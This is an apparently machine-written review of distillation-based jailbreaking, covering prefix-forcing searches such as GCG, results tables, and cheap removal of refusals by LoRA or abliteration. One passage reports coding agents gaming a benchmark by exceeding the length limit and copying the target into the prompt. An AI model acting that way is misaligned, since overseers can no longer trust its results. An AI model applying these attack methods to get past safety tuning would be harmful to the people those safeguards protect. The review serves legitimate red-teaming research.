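# Distillation-based jailbreaking: making a safety-tuned model imitate an unsafe fine-tune of itself

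## Background: safety tuning, jailbreaks and distillation

Distillation-based jailbreaking is a way of finding prompts that make a safety-tuned language model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. An experimenter copies the model, retrains the copy until it no longer refuses, and then searches for text that makes the original, with its weights unchanged, behave like the copy. The search can match either the probabilities the two models give to each next word or the intermediate values they compute to produce those probabilities. Thompson and Sklar, then at Confirm Labs, described the method in *FLRT* (2024). They took the idea of imitation from distillation, which engineers had used for about a decade to compress large neural networks into small ones.

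### Language models and the residual stream

A language model takes a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The weather today is", a model might give "sunny" a probability of 0.7, "cloudy" 0.2 and "cold" 0.1. To produce an answer, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The input at each step contains the user's prompt and the answer so far, so a change in the prompt can alter every token that follows. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same throughout.

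Almost all current language models are transformers. In the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave, a transformer first turns each token into a vector, the embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors, and a last step converts the result into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Each layer takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds its result back. The running total is the residual stream. For a given token it is, after layer $l$,

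$$x_l = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_l,$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and each $f$ is what one layer added. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Attention, one of the operations inside a layer, copies information from one token's stream into another's, and by that route the words of a prompt affect the words of the answer. Since layers communicate only through the residual stream, it is a convenient place to compare two models of the same design. The values a model computes there and elsewhere on the way to its output are its activations.

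### Refusals and jailbreaks

Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, teaches a model to predict all sorts of text, including text nobody would want a public assistant to write. Safety tuning then teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the traditional result at OpenAI as a refusal boundary, where the model either complies in full or declines outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. They found this training brittle when a prompt obscures the intent. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from a party planner or from somebody building explosives. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to training based on whether the answer itself is safe. The small open models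 that Thompson and Sklar attacked in 2024 were trained the older way, and "refusal" in the literature on these attacks mostly means the all-or-nothing behaviour.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety tuning taught it to refuse. Liang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *KDA*, write the search for one as an optimization problem. For a harmful request $Q$, find the prompt $A$ that maximizes

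$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,J(Q, R)\,],$$

where $R$ is the model's response to $A$ and $J$ is a judge that returns 1 if the response complies harmfully and 0 if it does not. The average of $J$ over many test requests is the attack success rate.

This quantity is nearly useless for guiding a search. Against a well-trained model, $J$ is 0 for almost every prompt, so it doesn't distinguish near misses from other failures. Automated attacks therefore optimize a proxy that changes gradually. GCG, a widely used method from 2023, uses the probability that the answer begins with a fixed agreeable phrase. Distillation-based jailbreaking instead uses the distance between the victim (the model under attack) and its unsafe copy.

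Either stand-in requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, gradients and activations. (A gradient measures how much a small change in each number the model computes with would change the objective.) An outsider who can only send text to a commercial model and read the reply has black-box access. Attackers with black-box access still often succeed. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time, even though developers' training against attacks had improved over the year.

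### Ordinary distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce what a teacher model computes. The purpose is usually to replace a large model, or an ensemble of models, with one that takes less compute to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and argued that a trained network's knowledge is best thought of as a mapping from inputs to outputs, separable from the weights that implement it.

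The main observation of Hinton and his co-authors is that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers contain useful information. An image classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but a far larger one than it gives "carrot". The label "BMW" alone leaves out this difference. A student trained on the teacher's full list of probabilities, which they call soft targets, therefore gets more information from each example.

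Often the small probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. The remedy is a temperature $T$ in the softmax, the formula that turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at the normal temperature, $T = 1$. At $T = 4$, the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order is the same, but the less likely tokens now have probabilities large enough to matter. The teacher and student both use the raised temperature during training, and the student returns to $T = 1$ afterwards.

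On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the examples they used for the transfer. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, mainly because its bias term for the class "3" was far too low. After they corrected the bias, the student misclassified only 14 of the threes, because it had learned about them from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits.

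To train a student this way one needs a measure of how far its distribution $q$ is from the teacher's distribution $p$. Two are in common use, and they are close relatives. Cross-entropy is

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_x p(x) \log q(x),$$

and Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = H(p, q) - H(p, p).$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The entropy of the teacher's distribution, $H(p,p)$, does not depend on the student, so any change to the student that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

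Suppose the teacher gives "sunny", "cloudy" and "cold" the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is about 1.50 and the teacher's entropy is about 0.80, so the KL divergence is about 0.70. The divergence comes mainly from "sunny", which has a much higher probability under the teacher than under the student. Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence to about 0.82. In the original order, the teacher's probabilities are the weights in the sum, so a mismatch counts most on tokens with a high probability under the teacher.

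A student can learn to copy its teacher's intermediate layers as well as its outputs. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) used this method to train students that were thinner than their teachers but had more layers, because networks with many layers were hard to train from the output alone. They trained a "guided" layer in the middle of the student to predict the output of a layer in the middle of the teacher, called a hint, with half the squared distance between the two vectors as the loss. Because the student's layer was narrower, they added a small extra network to map its output to the size of the teacher's. They then trained the whole student on soft targets. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, a student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.6% accuracy, against 90.2% for its teacher of about 9 million.

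### Frozen weights and a variable prompt

In the work of both groups, learning means changing the student's weights. Distillation-based jailbreaking keeps the comparison with a teacher and forbids exactly that. Write $D$ for whichever distance is in use, cross-entropy on the outputs or squared distance between activations. Ordinary distillation looks for weights $W$ that minimize

$$D\big(\text{teacher}(x),\ \text{student}_W(x)\big)$$

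over many inputs $x$. The jailbreak looks for a text $a$ that minimizes

$$D\big(\text{teacher}(q),\ \text{victim}(a, q)\big)$$

for a request $q$. The teacher, an unsafe copy of the victim usually made by light fine-tuning, receives the bare request. The victim receives the same request with the text $a$ around it. Its weights are frozen, and the prompt is the only thing that can be learned.

Ordinary distillation trains a student through billions of small changes to its weights. Here only the prompt changes, and because a token is either in the prompt or not, the experimenter has to search by trying substitutions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible prompts of twenty tokens. Comparing the two models is simpler than it was for Romero and colleagues, who had to add a translating network. The teacher and victim have the same architecture, so Thompson and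 Sklar could subtract one residual stream from the other directly.

The idea had a precedent in image generation. Thompson and Sklar cite 2023 work by Chin and colleagues, who looked for problematic prompts by having an image model imitate the internal representations of a copy without safety filters.

The attack changes only the text given to the victim. One version of the objective uses the victim's activations, but the experimenter only reads them during the search to decide which candidate text is better. Anyone could type the final text into an unmodified copy of the victim.

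The frozen student also distinguishes this method from several others with similar names. In policy debates, "adversarial distillation" generally means copying a rival's product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) uses the phrase for training a model on another developer's outputs, often in breach of the terms of use, so that the copy acquires the capabilities without the safety measures. Other researchers use distillation to teach models to attack. Liang and colleagues trained one open model to write jailbreak prompts in the styles of three existing attack methods. *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) transfers a similar skill from a larger language model to a much smaller one. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more metaphorically, for running known attacks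 on a few development models and condensing the most effective prompts into a safety benchmark that others can regenerate when it becomes outdated.

### Why search for a prompt at all

An obvious objection to the procedure is that it requires the victim model's weights and its first step already produces a model that complies with harmful requests, so anyone who wanted harmful text could stop there.

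A reader raised this objection in July 2024, in the comments on a LessWrong post by mikes (2024), *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, which tried the new attack on a recently published defence. Ben Thompson, who comments there as tbenthompson, agreed that fine-tuning is all one needs to get forbidden output from an open model, and called it "trivially easy". He gave three other reasons to look for a prompt. First, a prompt that works is an adversarial example, which a developer can feed back into training so that the next version resists it. Second, the search may expose which internal circuitry is vulnerable. Third, and more tentatively, an attack aimed at a model's middle layers might work through meaning, since researchers often take those layers to hold concepts, with wording handled nearer the two ends. Such an attack might also work on other models.

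On this account, the method best suits developers, who have legitimate access to the weights and want to know how a model that the public can use only through text could fail. Someone attacking another company's closed model would use black-box methods instead. Thompson and Sklar also note that developers often already have a "helpful only" version of their model, one that never learned to refuse, and can use it as the teacher without making an unsafe copy.

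The reasons are not equally well supported. The uses in defence were still goals when Thompson listed them, and no defence had yet been trained to test them. The evidence on transfer is mixed. Thompson and Sklar optimized a single prompt against three small open models at once, then tested it on harmful requests that were not used in the search. It succeeded on 88% to 90% of these requests with the three original models. The rate was 69% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not used in the search, but only 12% to 15% on three versions of GPT-4 and 3% on Llama-3-8B, an open model about the same size as the original targets. At least for this prompt, the low rates would have discouraged an outsider hoping to use an open model to break a closed one.

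Thompson and Sklar also acknowledged that black-box attacks were roughly as effective as white-box attacks in 2024. They still argued for the harder white-box approach because they expected that, as developers fix the easy vulnerabilities, the remaining ones will be difficult to find without looking inside the model.

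## Token search toward a fixed opening

An automated white-box attack combines an objective, which is a formula for scoring prompts, with a search, which is a procedure for proposing new prompts to score. Papers often publish the two under one name. Distillation-based jailbreaking changes the objective, while GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is a search. Researchers usually pair GCG with an objective called prefix forcing, which favours prompts that make the victim likely to open its answer with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here is". But GCG can also minimize the distance to an unsafe teacher, and other searches can force an opening, so when a new attack does better than an old one, the improvement may come from either part.

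### Why score only the opening

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues explained the appeal of a short target in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023). A program has to generate the answer one token at a time to test a prompt, then trace the effect back through all of those steps to learn how to change it. There is also rarely one exact answer to aim for. If the experimenter fixes the first few words in advance, a transformer can compute the probabilities of all of them in a single pass. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that began with something harmful would then continue without further intervention.

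A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, with an agreeable opening as its target. They considered forcing a complete answer, but that would single out one of many acceptable texts and fit only one request. Forcing just the word "Sure" was too loose, because a prompt could achieve it by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. So they used an opening that agrees and restates the request, which for a harmless request might be "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes". They hoped that if this was the model's most likely reply, the model would go on to give the recipe.

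With $q$ for the request and $a$ for the attack text, as before, and $t_1, \dots, t_F$ for the tokens of the opening, the prefix-forcing loss is

$$L(a) = -\sum_{i=1}^{F} \log p(t_i \mid a, q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the victim gives to each token after the prompt and the earlier part of the opening. Thompson and Sklar divide the sum by $F$, which does not affect which prompt is best. The loss is zero when the victim is certain to produce the opening.

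Suppose the opening is "Sure here is" and the victim gives its three tokens the probabilities 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9. The loss is about 5.4. If a different prompt raises the first probability to 0.02, the loss falls to about 4.7. The victim would almost certainly refuse either prompt, but the lower loss shows that the second is slightly better.

### How GCG searches

An objective didn't help much until there was a search strong enough to optimize it. Carlini and colleagues tried two existing searches. The better one succeeded in 84% of attempts on GPT-2, which had no safety tuning, but in only 8% on Vicuna, a chat model with some safety tuning. They warned against taking this as evidence that Vicuna was safe, because the searches also failed in test cases where brute force had shown that a working prompt existed.

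GCG starts by attaching an arbitrary suffix of tokens to the request. It then repeats four steps.

1. It computes a gradient. For every position in the suffix and every token in the vocabulary, the gradient gives an estimate of how much the loss would change if that token stood in that position.
2. It makes a shortlist of promising tokens for each position and builds a batch of candidate suffixes. Each candidate differs from the current suffix by one swap, which the program draws at random from the shortlists.
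3. It runs the victim on every candidate and calculates the actual loss.
4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

The third step is necessary because the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a swap, since replacing "river" with "lamp" is not a small change. Testing every swap would take too much computation, because a suffix of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000 has 640,000 possible single swaps. The gradient narrows these down to a group worth sampling from.

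Zou and colleagues adapted GCG from AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks one position in each round and considers replacements only there, whereas GCG considers all positions. When the model had to output an exact string, GCG succeeded in 88% of cases on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2-7B, an open chat model from Meta. AutoPrompt succeeded in 25% and 3%. Both methods used the same objective and the same number of candidates per round, so the difference comes from the search. The difference was much smaller when the model only had to go along with a harmful request, with GCG succeeding in 56% of cases on Llama-2 and AutoPrompt in 45%. An agreeable opening is probably an easier target than an arbitrary string, so the weaker search could often reach it too.

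### How the search in FLRT differs

Thompson and Sklar kept GCG's general loop of proposing, evaluating and selecting, but changed most of the details. To fill a position, their program picks at random from the tokens that a language model predicts could plausibly follow the text so far. They took this idea from BEAST, a 2024 method that writes an attack from left to right. The procedure they describe doesn't use the gradient to choose tokens. It proposes tokens that fit the text and relies on the evaluation step to find those that also lower the loss, whereas GCG proposes tokens that should lower the loss, however odd they look.

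GCG only swaps tokens, so the suffix stays the same length. Thompson and Sklar's program can also insert, delete or append tokens, and it can place text before the request as well as after it. They found that longer prompts reached lower losses once the search had levelled off.

Thompson and Sklar's third change, following earlier work by Hayase and colleagues, is to keep a buffer of the best prompts so far and explore from the best of them each round. GCG keeps only the best candidate from the latest round, even if it is worse than the previous round's prompt, so the loss can rise. The buffer stopped these increases. They also add a penalty to the objective for text that is hard to read, since a simple filter can catch gibberish.

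A search over tokens can find a sequence that no user could enter, because the same text breaks into different tokens when typed. For instance, it could place "sun" and "ny" side by side, but the tokenizer would turn the typed word into the single token "sunny". Thompson and Sklar therefore store the attack as ordinary text. They also noticed that when a long prompt started as random tokens, patches of English, French or Japanese appeared and grew. Each edit improved the fit with the neighbouring words, but nothing made separate patches use the same language.

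Thompson and Sklar changed both the search and the objective, so their improvement over GCG doesn't by itself show that distillation works better than prefix forcing. The argument for changing the objective has to rest on the flaws of prefix forcing.

### Agreeing, then refusing

The loss covers the first $F$ tokens of the answer and nothing after them. Many different answers can begin with the same words, and the probability of the opening is the sum of the probabilities of all of them, including those that go on to refuse. The chance of getting an answer that has the opening and also complies is therefore

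$$p(\text{opening}) \times p(\text{compliance} \mid \text{opening}),$$

and prefix forcing works directly on the first factor only. If the opening has a probability of 0.95 and the victim complies in a tenth of the answers that start that way, the attack works 9.5% of the time. Pushing the first factor all the way to 1 would raise that to just 10%.

Thompson and Sklar found that attacks on Llama-2 and Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, could fail even when the loss was close to zero. In one example, Llama-2 produced the whole agreeable opening, then added in the same sentence that the activity was illegal, and declined.

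They also found that the search repeatedly achieved such low losses by putting part of the target phrase into the prompt. Language models tend to repeat text from the prompt, so including "Sure, here is a" makes those words more likely in the answer but does little to make the model comply. Llama-2 was especially prone to start with the target phrase and then refuse when given prompts of this kind.

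Zou and colleagues had reported a related problem with GCG itself. They optimized suffixes on open models and periodically tested them on commercial ones during the search. The success rate on the commercial models rose at first as the loss fell, but later began to drop while the loss was still falling slowly. They took this as a sign of overfitting to the open models. That is a somewhat different problem from agreeing and then refusing, but in both cases more optimization of the same loss made the attack worse.

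The most thorough study of these failures is by Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*. They used GCG with the standard opening to make 800 attacks on four open models, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Google's Gemma-2, and labelled all the responses by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Zhu and colleagues sorted the failures into three types:

- a direct refusal, where the model declines from the start;
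- an incomplete answer, where it gives the opening and then stops or adds a disclaimer;
- an unfaithful answer, where it carries on at length but doesn't deliver what the user asked for, for example by treating the request as a joke or as a question about a video game.

Llama-2, the oldest of the models, mostly refused directly. Gemma-2 rarely did, and nearly always gave the opening followed by an incomplete or unfaithful answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models to recover after a bad start, possibly using the openings that attackers favour.

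Zhu and colleagues grouped the attacks by final loss. Attacks with lower losses led to fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80% in every group.

To test whether a stronger search would have found prompts that worked properly, Zhu and colleagues skipped the search and supplied the standard opening directly. Anyone running an open model can do this by writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue. Supplying the opening is equivalent to a search that has driven the loss to exactly zero. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG, because the models still gave incomplete and unfaithful answers, which a better search alone could not fix.

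### Changing only the opening

The standard opening can also be unnatural for a particular model. On one harmful request, Thompson and Sklar found that Llama-3-8B gave "Here" a probability of $4 \times 10^{-6}$ as its first word and "Sure" a probability of $8 \times 10^{-15}$, making "Here" 500 million times more likely. The loss on the first token alone starts at about 12 with "Here" and about 32 with "Sure", so a search targeting "Sure" has to reduce the loss much more.

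Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing "Sure, here is" with "Here is" on Llama-3 and running GCG again. The final losses were consistently lower, while success rates stayed the same or improved slightly. An easier opening helps the search, but the model can still refuse after producing it.

They therefore looked for openings that met two conditions. The victim should be fairly likely to produce the opening, and once it has done so, it should usually go on to a full answer. Candidates came from the answers of uncensored models, cut off at various lengths. The two conditions often conflict, because a longer opening commits the victim more firmly but is harder to force, so Zhu and colleagues ranked candidates by a weighted combination. In one version, the search could aim for any of several openings $y$ in a set $Y$, with the loss

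$$-\log \sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid a, q).$$

Because the probabilities add up, a prompt scores well if the victim is likely to use any one of them.

The table shows their results, in percent, for GCG with a 40-token suffix. The last column is for a single selected opening. The search was the same in both cases.

| Victim | Direct refusal, standard opening | Incomplete, standard opening | Unfaithful, standard opening | Success, standard opening | Success, selected opening |
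|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.7 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 26.1 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.3 | 21.8 | 24.5 | 16.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 16.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.3 | 11.6 | 73.7 | 9.5 | 51.0 |

On Llama-3, the success rate rose from about 16% to 70%. It rose least on Llama-2, which fits the earlier diagnosis that the main problem there was direct refusal. Allowing several openings made almost no difference on Llama-3 but raised the rate on Llama-3.1 to 61%.

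A weakness of the experiment is that the same automated judge helped select the openings and then scored the attacks, which could favour openings that this judge happens to score highly. Zhu and colleagues used three other judges to check a related experiment, in which GCG wrote the whole prompt. By those judges' scores, success on Llama-3 was 14% to 38% with the standard opening and 82% to 84% with the selected one, so the improvement doesn't depend on their own judge. They also note that none of the answers contained materially harmful information beyond what is already online.

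Older results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Zhu and colleagues found that existing judges could report a success rate of nearly 40% on Gemma-2 where people found 10%. Many GCG studies used an even cruder test, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared that test with GPT-4o's judgement on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The phrase test gave a success rate of 93.3% and GPT-4o gave 62.6%. The phrase test is especially likely to miscount the failures that prefix forcing produces, because an answer that agrees to the request and then drifts away from it easily passes.

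The jump on Llama-3 also complicates the case for distillation, because some of the benefit of a teacher may come from having a better opening to aim for. Thompson and Sklar take their opening from text that the unsafe teacher writes, and Zhu and colleagues took theirs from uncensored models. Zhu and colleagues stayed with prefix forcing, partly because they expected that imitating a teacher's varied answers would take many samples.

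### Searches since GCG

Researchers have published dozens of variations on GCG, mostly tested on different models with different amounts of compute. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 searches using the same prefix-forcing objective and the same compute limit, on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. For each harmful request, they ranked the searches by the lowest loss each one reached.

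PAL had the best average rank, about 3, followed by MAC at about 3.5. GCG, the original method, was still near the top at about 4.5 after three years of new methods. PAL makes small changes to how GCG samples candidates, and MAC carries over part of the gradient from earlier rounds. Differences of less than about 1.5 places could be due to chance, so PAL is reliably better than GCG, but MAC may not be.

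The ranking also suggests which steps in GCG matter. HotFlip, which follows the gradient and never checks the loss of its candidates, came last by a clear margin. RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers but does check the loss, ranked about fifth, level with GCG. Checking the loss thus seems to contribute more than the gradient does, though PAL's lead over RAL suggests that the gradient still helps. Thompson and Sklar's decision not to use the gradient therefore looks reasonable, but their search was not among the 14, and the ranking doesn't account for readability, which was one of their main aims.

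Ben-Tov and Sharif found that searches with lower losses also had higher jailbreak success, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Zhu and colleagues found that lower loss barely changed the failure rate. These findings are compatible because Zhu and colleagues compared attacks from a single search, most of which had got reasonably close to the target, while Ben-Tov and Sharif compared different searches, including some so weak that they seldom produced the opening. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how high the success rates were. In a separate comparison with the search held fixed, targets from a jailbroken copy of the victim did better than the standard opening.

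It is less certain how GCG performs on larger models. In a small study from the company Hydrox AI, Tan and colleagues reported success rates of 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on one with a billion and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the decline to model size, but the models also differ in developer and training, and the runs were short. The low figure for the largest model may therefore reflect its safety tuning or a search that stopped too early.

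AI systems wrote the newest searches. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 33 earlier methods, their results and a fixed computing budget, and asked them for a better method. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a new search program, tested it, looked at the result and tried again. The objective was still the loss on a fixed target. In the main experiment, the targets were random token strings, so that agents couldn't exploit the meaning of the text.

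On new targets across five models, the best agent-written searches reached an average loss of 1.85, compared with 4.43 for GCG and 2.51 for the best earlier method after automatic tuning of its settings. But a tuned version of GCG did better than the agents' searches on Llama-2-7B, and an older method called ADC did better on Gemma-2-2B. Panfilov and colleagues say that the agents mostly combined and tuned existing ideas. During development, Claude reached a best loss of 2.12 when it had only GCG to start from and 0.12 when it had the full library.

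The new searches also worked in realistic attacks. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether messages are safe, they succeeded on up to 80% of new requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Against a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents, they succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned method. But the target in both tests was essentially the entire output the attacker wanted, a verdict of "safe" in the first and a single word in the second, so neither model could produce the target and then reverse itself later in a long answer. The results show that searches have become better at reaching a fixed target, but not how reliably reaching one leads to a complete harmful answer.

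Some agents also found ways to lower the loss without improving the search. Late in one run, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit and reuse the best suffix from previous attempts. GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that the prompt was longer than the target, so it could copy the target into the starting prompt. That gave a lower loss than any legitimate entry in the comparison on that model, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded the result. Thompson and Sklar's search had found the same trick on Llama-2 two years earlier.

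## The unsafe copy that serves as teacher

Prefix forcing requires the experimenter to guess how a compliant answer would begin, whereas distillation-based jailbreaking takes that beginning from the toxified teacher, an unsafe copy of the victim. Thompson and Sklar keep the start of the teacher's reply and feed the same tokens to the victim. They then search for a prompt that makes the victim's probabilities or activations at each token roughly match the teacher's.

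### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Thompson and Sklar made their teachers with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, explain the arithmetic. Where the original model multiplies a vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model computes

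$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

Training changes only the matrices $A$ and $B$, while $W$ stays frozen. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while an $A$ with 10 rows and a $B$ with 10 columns hold 20,000 in total. Their product has the same shape as $W$, so it can change any entry, but the overall change has rank at most 10. Training $A$ and $B$ takes much less memory than training $W$ itself, and the result fits in a small file that anyone can attach to the original model.

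$B$ starts at zero, so $BAx$ is zero and the copy begins training identical to the victim. Any later difference between the two models comes from the fine-tuning, which suits an attack that works by measuring such differences.

LoRA seems to be nearly as effective as fine-tuning all the weights, even though it trains far fewer parameters. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from 21 open models by several methods and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. LoRA on harmful examples averaged 0.81, and fine-tuning all the weights averaged 0.82.

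### What it costs to remove refusals

Thompson and Sklar used about 2,500 training examples, which now looks generous.

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 and used one GPU to fine-tune away the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then Meta's most capable open model. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, while the fine-tuned copy refused 5. The copy scored 0.63 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.62 for the original. It also complied with most of 103 requests about copyright, a subject missing from the fine-tuning data. A teacher needs to generalize this way because it has to answer requests it never saw in training.

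The cost of removing safety tuning soon fell. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports stripping it from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70B version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Thompson and Sklar put the cost of one attack on a model of about 7 billion parameters at less than a dollar. A teacher is therefore cheap to make, and the experimenter can reuse it for every request.

The number of examples needed also fell. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters on 51 harmful examples, and also removed refusals from most of them by editing the weights directly. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of a set of dangerous biology requests, while the altered copies complied with up to 95%. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) describes removing refusals almost completely with as few as ten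 harmful examples.

This has changed little with newer models and defences. Hossain and colleagues used a stricter test than most, counting only copies that kept at least 90% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All 21 models still scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after the most effective attack. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had hardened against these or similar attacks. In smaller trials, two models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to alter as 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

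Some companies keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it through an interface. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku this way. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request in the test, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all three scored above 80%. Murphy and colleagues thought a simple filter on the models' outputs would have stopped their attacks, so providers may have closed this route since.

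An outsider could not use such a copy as a teacher anyway, because they would not have white-box access to either the copy or the original. The company could run the whole procedure itself.

Removing refusals takes little training because fine-tuning doesn't have to teach the model anything about the forbidden subjects. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) states that the underlying capabilities "stay in the parameters" after safety tuning. This also makes the unsafe copy a reasonable teacher for the victim to imitate. If the copy had acquired its knowledge from the harmful examples, only a prompt containing that knowledge could make the victim reproduce it.

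### Fine-tuned, abliterated and helpful-only teachers

The ideal teacher would differ from the victim only in whether it refuses. Each of the available kinds changes something else too.

A fine-tuned copy picks up the style of its training examples. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their models harmless trivia questions and had another language model grade the answers. The fine-tuned copies typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, though the drop was smaller in larger models. Copies fine-tuned on harmless examples also lost quality, so harmful content can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed, so the copies seem to have kept their knowledge but become worse at writing answers.

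Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its weights to delete the refusal direction, a direction in activation space that refusing depends on. The edit takes a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single GPU, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026). Dombrowski and colleagues found that abliterated copies answered trivia about as well as the originals. This may be partly because the researchers accepted only a direction whose removal left the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts unchanged. A teacher made this way should differ from the victim mainly on requests that the victim would refuse.

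Ben-Tov and Sharif used an abliterated copy of Google's Gemma-3-12B as their teacher. With this teacher, their prompts' median success on new requests was more than 1.5 times as high as with a standard opening.

Abliteration doesn't always work. Young applied several versions of it to five pairs of older and newer open models, then counted refusals on 972 harmful requests. With methods that delete one or more directions, the newer model's remaining refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. In one case, a model refused more often than it had before editing. A teacher is useless for any requests it still refuses, but the experimenter will notice the refusals as soon as it responds.

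The edit can also have side effects that are harder to spot. Young limited how much each edit could change the probabilities of an answer's first token, measured by KL divergence, but found that this did not guarantee the model kept its abilities. Young also cites work in which abliteration made a model's decisions more optimistic on a task unrelated to refusal.

The third candidate is the "helpful-only" model that a developer may already have. The term is loose. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, its announcement of the Safety Gap Toolkit, uses it for open models with their safeguards removed, while Thompson and Sklar use it for a model that never learned to refuse.

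How well a helpful-only model would serve as the teacher depends on how it was trained. If the developer adds safety tuning as a last step, the victim is trained directly from the helpful-only model, and the two should differ in little besides refusal. If the developer trained the two separately from an earlier point, they may also differ in tone, formatting and anything else that either learned after the split. In both cases, the teacher would avoid the loss of answer quality that a quick fine-tune can cause. Thompson and Sklar only suggest using a helpful-only model, and they fine-tuned all of their own teachers.

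The published results also don't show whether a fine-tuned or an abliterated teacher works better. Thompson and Sklar used a fine-tuned teacher and Ben-Tov and Sharif used an abliterated one, but their victim models, search methods and tests also differed. Based on side effects alone, an abliterated copy looks preferable wherever the edit succeeds.

### Why the teacher is a copy of the victim

Thompson and Sklar made a separate teacher for each victim, even when they were optimizing one prompt against several victims at once. An experimenter could instead use one of the many uncensored models available for download.

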